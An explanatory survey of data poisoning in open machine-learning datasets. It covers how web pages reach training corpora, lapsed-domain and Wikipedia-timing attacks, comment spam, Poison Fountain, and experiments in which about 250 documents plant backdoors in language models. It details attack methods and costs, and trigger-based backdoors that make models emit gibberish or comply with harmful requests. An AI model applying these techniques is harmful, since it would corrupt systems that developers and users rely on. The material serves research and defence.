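# Data poisoning and hidden manipulation of open datasets for machine learning

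## How training datasets are built and what it means to poison one

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that a machine learning model trained on it behaves as someone other than its developer wants. A model learns from examples rather than hand-written rules. A training program adjusts the model's many numbers, called weights, until it can predict things like the next word of a text or the label of an image well on those examples. Whoever supplies the examples therefore has some control over how the model behaves.

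Most training examples for large language models come from the public web, which anyone can write to. The people who turn the web into a dataset throw away most of what they collect and repeat some of what they keep. These choices, from collection up to training, are usually called curation, and they change what a model learns whether or not an attacker is involved.

### One web page's route into a model

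Anyone can put up a web page, and a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, may come across it. Many open datasets start from the crawls of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2007 and gives the archive away. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the crawl saved 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks. About a third of the addresses were new to the archive.

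What happens to the page next depends on who picks up the archive. An unusually full public account exists for Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the number of web documents left after each step:

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Captures in 104 Common Crawl releases | 252.6 billion |
| Simple rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
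| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection for the final mix | 3.15 billion |

Before any of this, a program has to extract the readable text from each page's code and leave out the menus and cookie notices. Common Crawl offers a ready-made text version, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that it kept too much of this clutter. Models scored better when trained on text the researchers had extracted themselves.

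Simple filters then drop pages that come from blocklisted spam and adult sites, are too short or too long, are full of symbols or repetition, or are not in English. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that only about 40% of the documents extracted from Common Crawl pass as English. The next step removes copies. When a page has several near-identical versions, the Olmo 3 pipeline keeps the one the crawler saved last.

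A quality filter then scores the remaining pages. The Olmo 3 team trained theirs on instruction data, chat logs and plain-language explanations as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones, so "quality" here means something like resemblance to a helpful answer. The score and a topic label together determine how often a page appears in the training data. In one example curve from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times each.

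Inclusion probability is the chance that something placed on the web ends up in a finished dataset. In the table, only about one capture in eighty reaches the final mix, but most of the losses come from filtering and the removal of exact copies. Up to a quarter of the 12.8 billion distinct texts left after both steps reached the mix, though the true share may be lower because the mix repeats some pages. A fluent English page about bicycles therefore has a much better chance of inclusion than one in eighty.

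If the page survives, the model is trained on it during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), three quarters of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic papers, code and mathematics. A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens followed, and over a fifth of that was web text from the upper quality tiers, so a page rated highly can be used again. The team also used another company's model to rewrite mathematical web pages into cleaner exercises and trained on the results, so a page's content can reach a model in words its author never wrote.

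Later stages of training rely less on web pages. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour, typically a request and a good response. Preference training uses pairs of answers, with one marked as better. The bicycle page is unlikely to appear in either. However, many assistants look up documents when a user asks a question, a step called retrieval, and this can bring in a page that every filter rejected.

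### What "open" means

The word covers several arrangements, and they leave different doors open.

Anyone can download Common Crawl's archive of raw web pages, and anyone with a website may have their pages included in it. Site owners can opt out by blocking the crawler or sending a legal request. Common Crawl publishes a list of those requests, along with advice to businesses on why their content should be in AI training data. Businesses can therefore have ordinary commercial reasons for wanting to influence what models learn.

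Anyone can read filtered corpora such as FineWeb (15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls) and Dolma 3 (the data behind Olmo 3), but outsiders can add to them only through their sources. FineWeb draws on web crawls, while Dolma 3 also includes code from the sharing site GitHub, research papers and Wikipedia, all of which outsiders can contribute to directly. Both teams released their processing code along with the data. The Olmo 3 team released both the 9-trillion-token pool and the 6-trillion-token mix drawn from it, so outsiders can see what the last round of selection left out. Such openness is unusual. Many "open" models have public weights but secret data; Penedo and colleagues name Llama 3 and Mixtral as examples.

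Image datasets often contain links instead of the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists web addresses and captions for images stored on other people's servers. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) attributes this practice to storage costs, privacy and copyright. The images behind the larger LAION-5B, which has five billion entries, would fill several hundred terabytes. Each user downloads the images afresh, and split-view poisoning exploits the possibility that an image has changed since the list's makers saw it.

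Instruction datasets, used for fine-tuning, are tiny by comparison. Stanford researchers made Alpaca in 2023 by having an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions with answers, so the dataset's contents depend heavily on that model. A determined person could read all of them. Outsiders can't add to the original dataset, but anyone can publish an altered copy.

### Poisoning as a mixture

Let P stand for the distribution of clean examples and Q for the distribution of the attacker's examples. Let e be the poison rate, the poisoned share of the training data. Training on poisoned data then means training on

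(1 − e)P + eQ

Each example comes from the poisoned distribution Q with probability e and from the clean distribution P otherwise. An attacker who adds m examples to n clean ones produces a poisoning rate of e = m/(n + m). The rate can be measured in documents or tokens, and the two measures differ when poisoned documents are longer or shorter on average than clean ones.

A few false values can distort an average. If 98 thermometers read 20 degrees and someone adds two false readings of 520, the mean rises from 20 to 30. The shift equals the false readings' share of the data times their distance from the true value, so an attacker who controls only a small share can compensate with extreme values. If readings above, say, 60 are discarded, two false readings can raise the mean by less than one degree.

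For a fitted line, position matters as well as size. Nine points lying exactly on y = x, with x running from 1 to 9, give a best-fitting line with slope 1. Adding one false point makes the poison rate one in ten, wherever the point is placed. At x = 20, y = 0, it lowers the least-squares slope to about −0.03, making the line almost flat. At x = 5, y = 0, it leaves the slope at exactly 1 and lowers the whole line by half a unit.

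We can extend the example by giving every point a second input, t, which equals 0 for all nine clean points, and fitting y = a + bx + ct. The clean data carry no information about c. Adding one poisoned point with t = 1, x = 5 and y = −100 sets c to −105 and leaves a and b unchanged. The model still passes every test on clean data, but its prediction falls by 105 whenever t = 1. This is a simple backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present, here t = 1. A neural network has no separate input for the trigger and must learn to detect it, which usually takes more than one poisoned example, but clean tests miss the backdoor for the same reason, which is that they don't contain the trigger.

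Curation complicates the formula, because the e that counts is the rate in the data the model finally reads. If clean examples end up in the mix c times on average and poisoned ones d times, the rate becomes

e′ = ed / ((1 − e)c + ed)

Suppose 0.1% of the pages in a pool are poisoned, clean pages average one copy each, and the poisoned pages score well enough to be put in a tier that the curator includes seven times. The model then trains on a mix with about 0.7% poison. If a filter instead removes 90% of the poisoned pages, the same effort by the attacker results in a rate of only about 0.01%.

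### What attackers want and what they can reach

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts poisoning attacks on predictive models partly by aim. Some attackers want to make a model so bad overall that people stop using it. These attacks are usually easy to notice because ordinary accuracy scores fall. Others want the model to make one specific error, such as a scanner passing a particular malicious file as safe, and otherwise work normally. A backdoor instead lets the attacker cause the error on any input by adding the trigger.

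An attacker might also want to change the opinions a language model expresses, an aim that fits badly into this scheme. For example, the attacker might want the model to speak slightly more favorably of a product or political party to every user, without any trigger. Testers can compare a wrong label with the right one, but contested questions may have no agreed answer. A tester who finds a bias must also show that it came from planted data rather than from what people ordinarily write on the web.

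Access varies just as much. An outsider can only change web pages. The attacker in Carlini and colleagues, for example, is relatively unskilled and short of money, and can tamper with a small number of addresses but can't edit the captions or the list. A contributor gives examples directly to the people building a dataset. In malware collections, the contributor often controls the file but not its label, which antivirus software assigns afterwards. A curator chooses the sources, filters and weights. In the formula, an outsider chooses Q but struggles to raise e, while a curator can alter P itself without adding poisoned examples.

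Many laboratory attacks assume that the attacker fully knows the training data and the learning algorithm, so their results are worst cases rather than predictions of real attacks.

All of this happens before or during training. An attacker can also leave the training data alone and alter an input to a finished model, for example by changing a photograph's pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier gets it wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, make the same distinction as most of the field. Adversarial attacks of this kind manipulate inputs at test time and need no access to training data, whereas poisoning injects malicious training samples. Backdoors involve both stages, since the attacker plants the behaviour in training and someone must later present the trigger. Documents planted for retrieval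 are also hard to classify, because they steer the model's answer without changing its weights.

### Early history

The first poisoning attacks targeted security tools that kept learning from incoming data. NIST dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers fed fake network traffic to a system that generated signatures for computer worms, causing it to learn the wrong signatures. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues attacked spam filters that learn from word frequencies. They sent messages that the filter would learn as spam, filled with words common in legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages. Both attacks aimed to degrade the system overall and assumed an attacker with thorough knowledge of how it worked.

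Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, calculated their poisoned data instead of crafting it by hand. A support vector machine separates two classes by finding the boundary with the widest margin between them. Their method took an image of one handwritten digit, labelled it as another, and adjusted its pixels step by step in whichever direction most increased the retrained classifier's error. With 100 clean training images, a single such image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they show, much more than the wrong label alone did. Results varied considerably between runs, as expected with so little data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a backdoor into a classifier of US street signs, so that it mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when a sticker was present. It lost less than one percentage point of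 accuracy on clean images. When they retrained the network on Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. The attacker in their scenario was the firm hired to train the model, which could change the data, settings or weights, rather than an outsider slipping images into a dataset.

### The curator's position

Honest dataset curators have much of the same power to change a model as a poisoner. While building FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models to compare processing choices, changing only the data within each comparison. Keeping only pages that a classifier rated as educational raised scores on a set of school science questions from 46% to 57%. Ettinger and colleagues tuned the proportions of their data mix against a set of benchmarks. When they used mathematics or coding benchmarks instead, the procedure produced a different mix that favoured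 the chosen skill. Both teams wanted better models and said what they did, but someone who wanted a worse or slanted model could use the same filters, weights and repeated copies.

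## How outsiders get material into public datasets

An outsider usually doesn't know which web pages a dataset's makers will use, but when the dataset is a public list of web addresses, anyone can see exactly which pages to change. Other datasets use copies of Wikipedia, which the site's operators long made on a predictable schedule. Carlini and colleagues designed an attack for each case and measured how much data it could have affected in 2022 and 2023.

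### Buying a lapsed domain

Datasets like LAION-400M are open to split-view poisoning because they list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images. A researcher who downloads one gets whatever each address returns that day, usually the image the dataset's makers saw or an error message. But when someone stops paying for a domain name, anyone else can register it and put a new image at the old address. The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, as long as they keep paying for the domain.

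The captions are part of the list, so the attacker can't change them. Carlini and colleagues therefore chose entries whose captions already suited the attack. An attacker who wants a model that matches images to text to mistake a certain photograph for an apple can buy lapsed domains whose images have captions mentioning apples, and put the photograph at those images' addresses. The team simulated this on its own copy of LAION-400M with ten target labels, replacing 1,000 images for each, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The attack worked for 60% of the targets. A similar attack made a safety filter flag harmless pictures as unsafe about 90% of the time.

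The team looked up every domain in ten image datasets in May and again in August 2022 to see how many images were exposed. It counted a domain as expired if no lookup found a record for it, and checked which expired domains a registrar would sell. It then calculated the share of each dataset that $1,000 would buy at 2023 prices, starting with the domains that offered the most images per dollar. The table shows six of the ten datasets, and its last two columns are lower bounds.

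| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

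In 2023, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 images, could be gained by buying lapsed domains for $60 a year. The same amount bought control of 0.01% of COYO-700M. These costs change over time as more domains lapse and domain prices change.

Older lists have generally lost more domains, but a new list can include lapsed domains too. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the domains they collected first had lapsed in the meantime.

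An old list of image links is dangerous only if people still download the images. To check whether they do, the team bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, logged the incoming requests and answered each with an error. It counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. More than 800 downloads met both conditions, and each could have received poisoned images.

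The team also checked whether someone had already done this by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. Among the CC-3M domains with more than ten images, one fitted the pattern. It belonged to a reseller whose site returned an advertisement for every image request, so people downloading CC-3M were getting advertisements with unrelated captions, apparently by accident. For LAION-400M, the team sampled a few thousand of the 5.6 million domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious, though the search could have missed a small attack.

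Some maintainers have responded. Six of the ten datasets now come with hashes, short fingerprints calculated from each image file, and the most popular download program can check them. For LAION-400M the check is optional, partly because it rejects harmless images that a site has resized or recompressed. Three datasets that appeared after the team first published its findings (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes. LAION has also removed a small subset of entries from LAION-5B as a safety fix and reissued it as Re-LAION-5B.

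Researchers still rebuild image datasets from lists of web addresses. *Theia* (2026) describes a download of 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a dataset that supplies labels and addresses but no pictures. So many links were dead that the downloader had to keep drawing replacements from 1.7 million other addresses. It rejected partial files and error pages saved as images, but would presumably have accepted a substituted image that arrived complete. The effect on commercial image generators is hard to judge. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), their developers have become cautious about disclosing training data, so outsiders can't easily tell how far current models rely on LAION.

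### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site, so dataset makers use the complete copies it offers for download, called dumps or snapshots. Editors undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so an edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before the next dump. But if someone edits an article just before the dump program reaches it, the snapshot keeps the edit permanently, even if editors revert it minutes later, and so does every dataset built from that snapshot. Carlini and colleagues call timing an edit this way frontrunning.

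The attack depends on predicting when a given article will be copied into a Wikipedia dump. English Wikipedia's dumps started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so each article was copied at about the same point in every dump. Wikipedia's public edit history shows roughly when an article was copied in past dumps, because the copying happened between the last edit that a dump included and the first one it missed. From these past timings, researchers could usually predict when an article would next be copied to within about half an hour.

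An attacker can miss by editing too late, after the program has passed, or too early, so that editors revert the change before the program arrives. The team let *a* stand for the shift, in minutes, between an article's predicted turn and the malicious edit. The share of edits that end up in the snapshot is then

A(a) = the average over all articles of (1 − r) × s

where r is the chance that editors revert the edit before the program arrives, and s is 1 if the edit was in time and 0 if it was late. Editing earlier makes s more likely to be 1 but raises r. At the best value of *a*, the result was 6.5% of English Wikipedia.

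The calculation uses cautious assumptions about timing and allows only one attempt per article. It also assumes that someone could edit the whole encyclopedia without running into rate limits or bans, which the team considers unrealistic. The team made no edits and inferred everything from the public record. The 6.5% figure is better read as the chance that one well-timed edit to a typical article ends up in the dataset, which is still high for an attacker interested in a few hundred articles.

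Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets. Of 35 other languages the team examined, 22 were more exposed than English, and the median was 8.2%. A smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy and changes less between dumps, so the timing is easier to predict. Datasets in those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia because less other text is available.

Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, has since been replacing the process behind these numbers. Its engineers moved to deprecate the old dumps in autumn 2025, according to their public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator, and Wikimedia's download page now directs users to a new type of export. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2025) gives the engineers' reason, which was that they wanted guaranteed service levels. The 6.5% therefore describes the old system, and someone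 would have to measure the timing of the new exports to know whether the attack has become harder.

Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, also offers snapshots on a schedule that each customer chooses. An attacker would find such a schedule harder to guess, but this protects only the datasets whose makers use the service.

### Commenting on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Most of the rest come from ordinary websites, and an attacker has no list of which ones a crawler will save. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who makes up for this with volume, by posting comments automatically on a very large number of sites. They call their method for estimating how many of the comments would reach a dataset HALFLIFE. It multiplies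 three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

A research team scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and detected comment sections on 3.4% of them. The team then replaced the existing comments in saved copies of those pages with short questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words, and ran Dolma 3's text extraction program on the copies. The program removes page clutter and discards some comments with it, but it kept 71.9% of the planted ones.

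For the third, the team applied Dolma 3's filters in order. The simple rules kept 28.8% of the pages. Checks for English text kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained, which leaves 5.5%. Removing copies made no further difference. For a million crawled pages, the numbers work out like this:

| Stage | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Crawled pages | 1,000,000 |
| With a comment section | 34,000 |
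| Planted comment survives extraction | 24,400 |
| Page passes simple rules | 7,040 |
| Page passes English checks | 2,840 |
| Page passes quality filter | 1,340 |

The result is an inclusion probability of about 0.13%.

Most of the losses at the filtering stage have little to do with the comments. The filters score whole pages, and a 40-word comment rarely changes the score. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned versions. The team also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival didn't improve significantly. An attacker would probably gain more from choosing better pages than from revising the comments.

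Graf and colleagues set a target of 250 included documents because Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that this many could plant a backdoor in models of several sizes. At 0.0013 included documents per page tried, reaching that target would take about 190,000 pages, but 97% of those have no comment section and require almost no effort from the attacker. The attacker would post about 6,300 comments, which is 250 / (0.719 × 0.055).

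The estimate treats every page with a comment section as usable by the attacker. In a separate, larger count by the same team, only 23% of such pages let people comment without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, and they survived at the same rate as the others, the inclusion probability would drop to about 0.03%. The attacker would then have to try more than 800,000 pages, but would still need to post only about 6,300 comments.

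The team also compares its 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% and concludes that comments could affect more data than all of Wikipedia. The first figure is a share of crawled pages, while the second is a share of finished documents. The poisoned pages would make up more than 0.13% of finished documents, because filtering removes most other pages too. But the comparison assumes that the attacker comments on every available page, which would mean about 73 million comments in a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, like the one from August 2026. The 250-document target is a far more realistic measure of the threat.

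All of these results come from simulation. The team posted comments only on its own websites, to confirm that they appeared in the saved page and the extracted text. Real sites have spam filters and moderators that can't be seen in a saved page, so 3.4% may be too high. The filtering results come from a single pipeline, and AI companies' own crawlers and filters may behave differently. Common Crawl had already saved the sampled pages, so it would capture a new comment only if its crawler returned before someone deleted the comment. But Dolma 3 draws on 104 crawls, so a comment that stays up may have several chances to be captured.

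### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements doesn't work as a way to get text into Common Crawl, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of sites and the site owners don't approve each advertisement. On most sites, the server sends a page that contains an empty slot and a small program. When the page opens in a browser, the program runs an auction, and the winning advertisement fills the slot. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sent it and never runs the program. Among more than a million advertising slots in its archive, 93% were empty placeholders, and the team found no text advertisements.

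Some crawlers do run the programs on a page. The study tested this on 10,000 pages, and most advertising slots filled. However, three quarters of the advertising units sat in separate frames whose contents browsers hide from the surrounding page, so their words never became part of its text. About 6% of the units added text to the page, but it was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code, and none of it came from advertisers. The study left out sponsored articles and other paid content that a site publishes as its own. That content is ordinary page text, so it could well end up in the crawled text, but the site owner has to agree to each piece.

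### What rewriting removes

Graf and colleagues also tested what happens to four types of poison when a language model rewrites web pages before training, as the Olmo 3 team did with mathematical pages. For each type, they had a small OpenAI model paraphrase between 257 and 310 pages in the style of Wikipedia.

Poison that depends on exact characters almost disappeared. Strings of random characters, meant to teach a model to answer with gibberish, survived on 1.2% of pages. Text that repeated a question word for word survived on 1.0%. A third type paired harmful answers with a trigger. The harmful content survived 70% of the time, but the trigger survived on only 6.7% of pages, and without the trigger a model can't learn the backdoor. The fourth type claimed that one company's product was better than another's, and survived on 65.3% of pages.

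A good paraphrase changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning, so rewriting is fairly effective against backdoors with fixed triggers but does little to stop slanted claims. The figures come from one rewriting model and one set of instructions, and a model told to check facts might do better against slanted claims.

### Poison Fountain

Some site owners use their own pages to corrupt training data. Poison Fountain, a project that drew press attention in January 2026, provides a feed to which they can direct crawlers. The feed generates new text and code on every request, with mistakes built in. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's website as saying "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The only source for the claim that the project's members work for major US AI companies is an unnamed insider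 who spoke to The Register, a technology news site.

The best evidence on this material comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who collected 2,000 responses from the feed in August 2026. Three reviewers checked 322 of them by hand and found at least one defect in 68%, most often broken logic, but also invented facts and misused programming functions. They found no defects in the other 32% of the supposed poison.

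The team then searched Common Crawl's releases from January to June 2026 and found 14 pages from the feed, all from the developer's own site. The only independently run copy the team knew of wasn't in the archive. Fourteen pages is tiny compared with the billions that Common Crawl saves, but the companies whose crawlers the project targets don't publish what they collect, and they may have picked up much more.

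Faulty pages that do get collected can pass the filters. The team rebuilt several public pipelines and ran the feed's output through them. The strictest pipeline kept 0.1% of the text, and the most lenient kept 50.8%. The filters of StarCoder2, a code model with a public pipeline, kept 93.6% of the faulty code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. However, that pipeline takes its files from code-sharing sites rather than web pages, so the faulty code would reach it only if someone uploaded it to one of those sites. At least one tool already automates such uploads.

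Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain has changed a model's behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on its output. A model would probably learn nothing in particular from the quantities seen so far, because they amount to a few unrelated errors among trillions of tokens. Each response from the feed contains different errors, whereas the 250 documents in the backdoor experiments all taught the same behaviour. The outcome could be different if many sites joined, or if the developer began repeating one falsehood.

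The project also seems to depend heavily on one person. Its developer wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit forum and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. Data poisoning accounted for only 4.6% of the 3,312 anti-AI actions that the team identified on Reddit.

A page made by a related tool, Nepenthes, has turned up in the finished dataset FineWeb. Nepenthes is a tarpit, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of linked pages full of machine-generated nonsense. It is meant to waste a crawler's time, but the crawler may save the pages. Common Crawl saved 53 pages from the Nepenthes maze in 2025, early enough for the FineWeb team to use them. Zhang and colleagues searched the parts of FineWeb that correspond to 36 of these pages and found one, with a time stamp that matched the archived copy to the second. When they ran the archived maze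 pages through their own version of FineWeb's filters, 3% survived. That is close to the one in 36 found in FineWeb, which gives some reason to trust estimates of this kind.

Planted falsehoods can also reach users without a model being trained on them. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search tool reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies after catching it from JD Vance. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that members of a Reddit forum had been spreading a made-up story about Vance's death to mislead AI systems. The tool combines information from several web sources when someone searches, and it seems to have distorted the forum's story into a new one. The episode shows that the forum's material can get into answers through retrieval, but it isn't evidence that any model learned the story in training.

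### Tampering with hosted datasets

An attacker could also alter a finished dataset on the site that hosts it, by taking over a maintainer's account or uploading a doctored copy under a similar name. This would avoid the crawler and the filters, and the attacker could change captions and labels as well as content. Hashes stored next to the data would be little help, because someone who controls the account could replace them too.

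The searches for real cases described above don't show how often this happens. Carlini and colleagues mention a compromised maintainer as a risk, but they assumed in their measurements that maintainers were honest. They looked for changes to the images a list links to, not to the list itself. Zhang and colleagues traced web pages but didn't test the tool that uploads faulty code, because running it would have meant creating accounts and publishing the code. The advertisements in CC-3M and the nonsense page in FineWeb are confirmed cases of unwanted material reaching a dataset's users, but in both cases the material came from the web and nobody had altered the hosted files.

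## How much poisoned data is needed

If an attack's success depends on the poison rate (the share of the training data that is poisoned), outsiders have little hope against the largest models, because the amount of poison has to grow with the training data. If it depends on the number of poisoned examples, a larger dataset gives no protection and may even help the attacker, since a larger crawl takes in more pages that anyone can write to. There is good evidence that backdoors depend on the number. The evidence is thinner for attacks that shift a model's behaviour in general, but it suggests that they depend on the rate.

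### The near-constant number

In earlier pretraining experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to write 260 million poisoned tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their datasets grew.

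The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. It ran every combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

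The backdoor made a model write gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says the team chose this behaviour partly because it can be measured straight after pretraining. A backdoor that inserts faulty code, for example, usually can't be tested until the model has had further training. The team gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a model's predictions, and it is very high for gibberish. An increase of more than 50 already meant the output was visibly damaged.

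With 100 documents the backdoor failed at every size. With 250 it worked at every size:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Increase in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

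The shares are calculated from the average length of the poisoned documents, which was 1,680 tokens. At that length, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, or about 0.00016% of 260 billion tokens.

The smallest model had the weakest backdoor, though it should have had the strongest if the share of poisoned data decided the outcome. The timing is also evidence against the share being decisive, because the gibberish appeared after roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents in models of every size. In the two largest models it began after 100 to 125, so the runs with only 100 may have had slightly too few.

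Model size and dataset size rose together in this comparison. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the extra clean text. The runs on half and double the data varied the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size, and the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. But fourfold is a narrow range, and Olmo 3 was trained on more than 20 times as many tokens as the largest model in the study. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern holds in larger models.

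The figure of 250 may also depend on document length. The documents in these runs were mostly poison and about thirty times as long as the planted comments that Graf and colleagues studied. Souly and colleagues didn't vary the length here, so 250 short comments might well be too few.

### What changes the number

The same team ran experiments that needed less compute on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published partly trained versions. They resumed its pretraining with poisoned data mixed in to make it switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, meaning the share of tests with the trigger in which the model did what the attacker wanted. The amount of earlier clean training also made little difference, as versions taken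 a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway and almost at the end all learned the backdoor after about four batches containing only poisoned examples.

A batch is a group of examples that the training program reads before adjusting the weights once. Four of Pythia's batches contain about 4,100 examples, far more than 250. The backdoors differ, but packing the poison into so few batches is probably part of the reason for the gap, because attacks with more poison per batch needed more poisoned examples in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments towards the new behaviour, and a batch provides only one, however many poisoned examples it contains. If so, poison spread over many pages would be more efficient than the same amount in one place.

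In fine-tuning, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. They fitted a formula to the results, in which *b* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the size of the dataset:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−k), where k = 0.86^b

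Each poisoned example cuts *k* by 14%. To keep the success rate the same, *k* × log *n* has to stay the same, and log *n* grows very slowly. Increasing *n* from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies log *n* by 5/3, which three or four extra poisoned examples offset. The researchers point out that other formulas would fit the same results, so this one does little more than describe the range they tested.

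They found similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service to switch languages. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

The training settings mattered much more than the amount of clean data. When the team cut the learning rate (how far the weights move at each adjustment) to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. In Llama, poison worked best when shuffled evenly through the data. Poison placed at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100 examples, but much less well if the learning rate shrank towards the end of training, as it often does. Poison placed at the beginning mostly wore off, although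 in one case 20 examples had an effect when they came first and none when they came last. The researchers have no good explanation for this exception.

The threshold differs for other behaviours. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor in a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, and varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 fine-tuning runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when poison made up nearly half the data. Reliable backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%. The study varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so it gives stronger evidence that a high share of poison isn't enough to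 create a backdoor than that a low share doesn't prevent one.

The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports success rates from 3% to 80% in three backdoor experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where only the choice of poisoned examples varied. Harder behaviours may also need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), triggers planted at rates of 0.01% and below fired on at most 1.4% of prompts after later training. "Near-constant" therefore means only that the number changes little as clean data grows, and 250 may not be enough for every backdoor or model.

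### When the share decides

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Phantom Transfer*, using an attack that has no trigger. They fine-tuned a model on answers from a second model instructed to love Catholicism, after filtering out references to the subject, and the fine-tuned model also came to favour Catholicism. Its preference depended on the poison rate rather than the number of poisoned examples. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which has twice as many poisoned examples but the same 40% poison rate.

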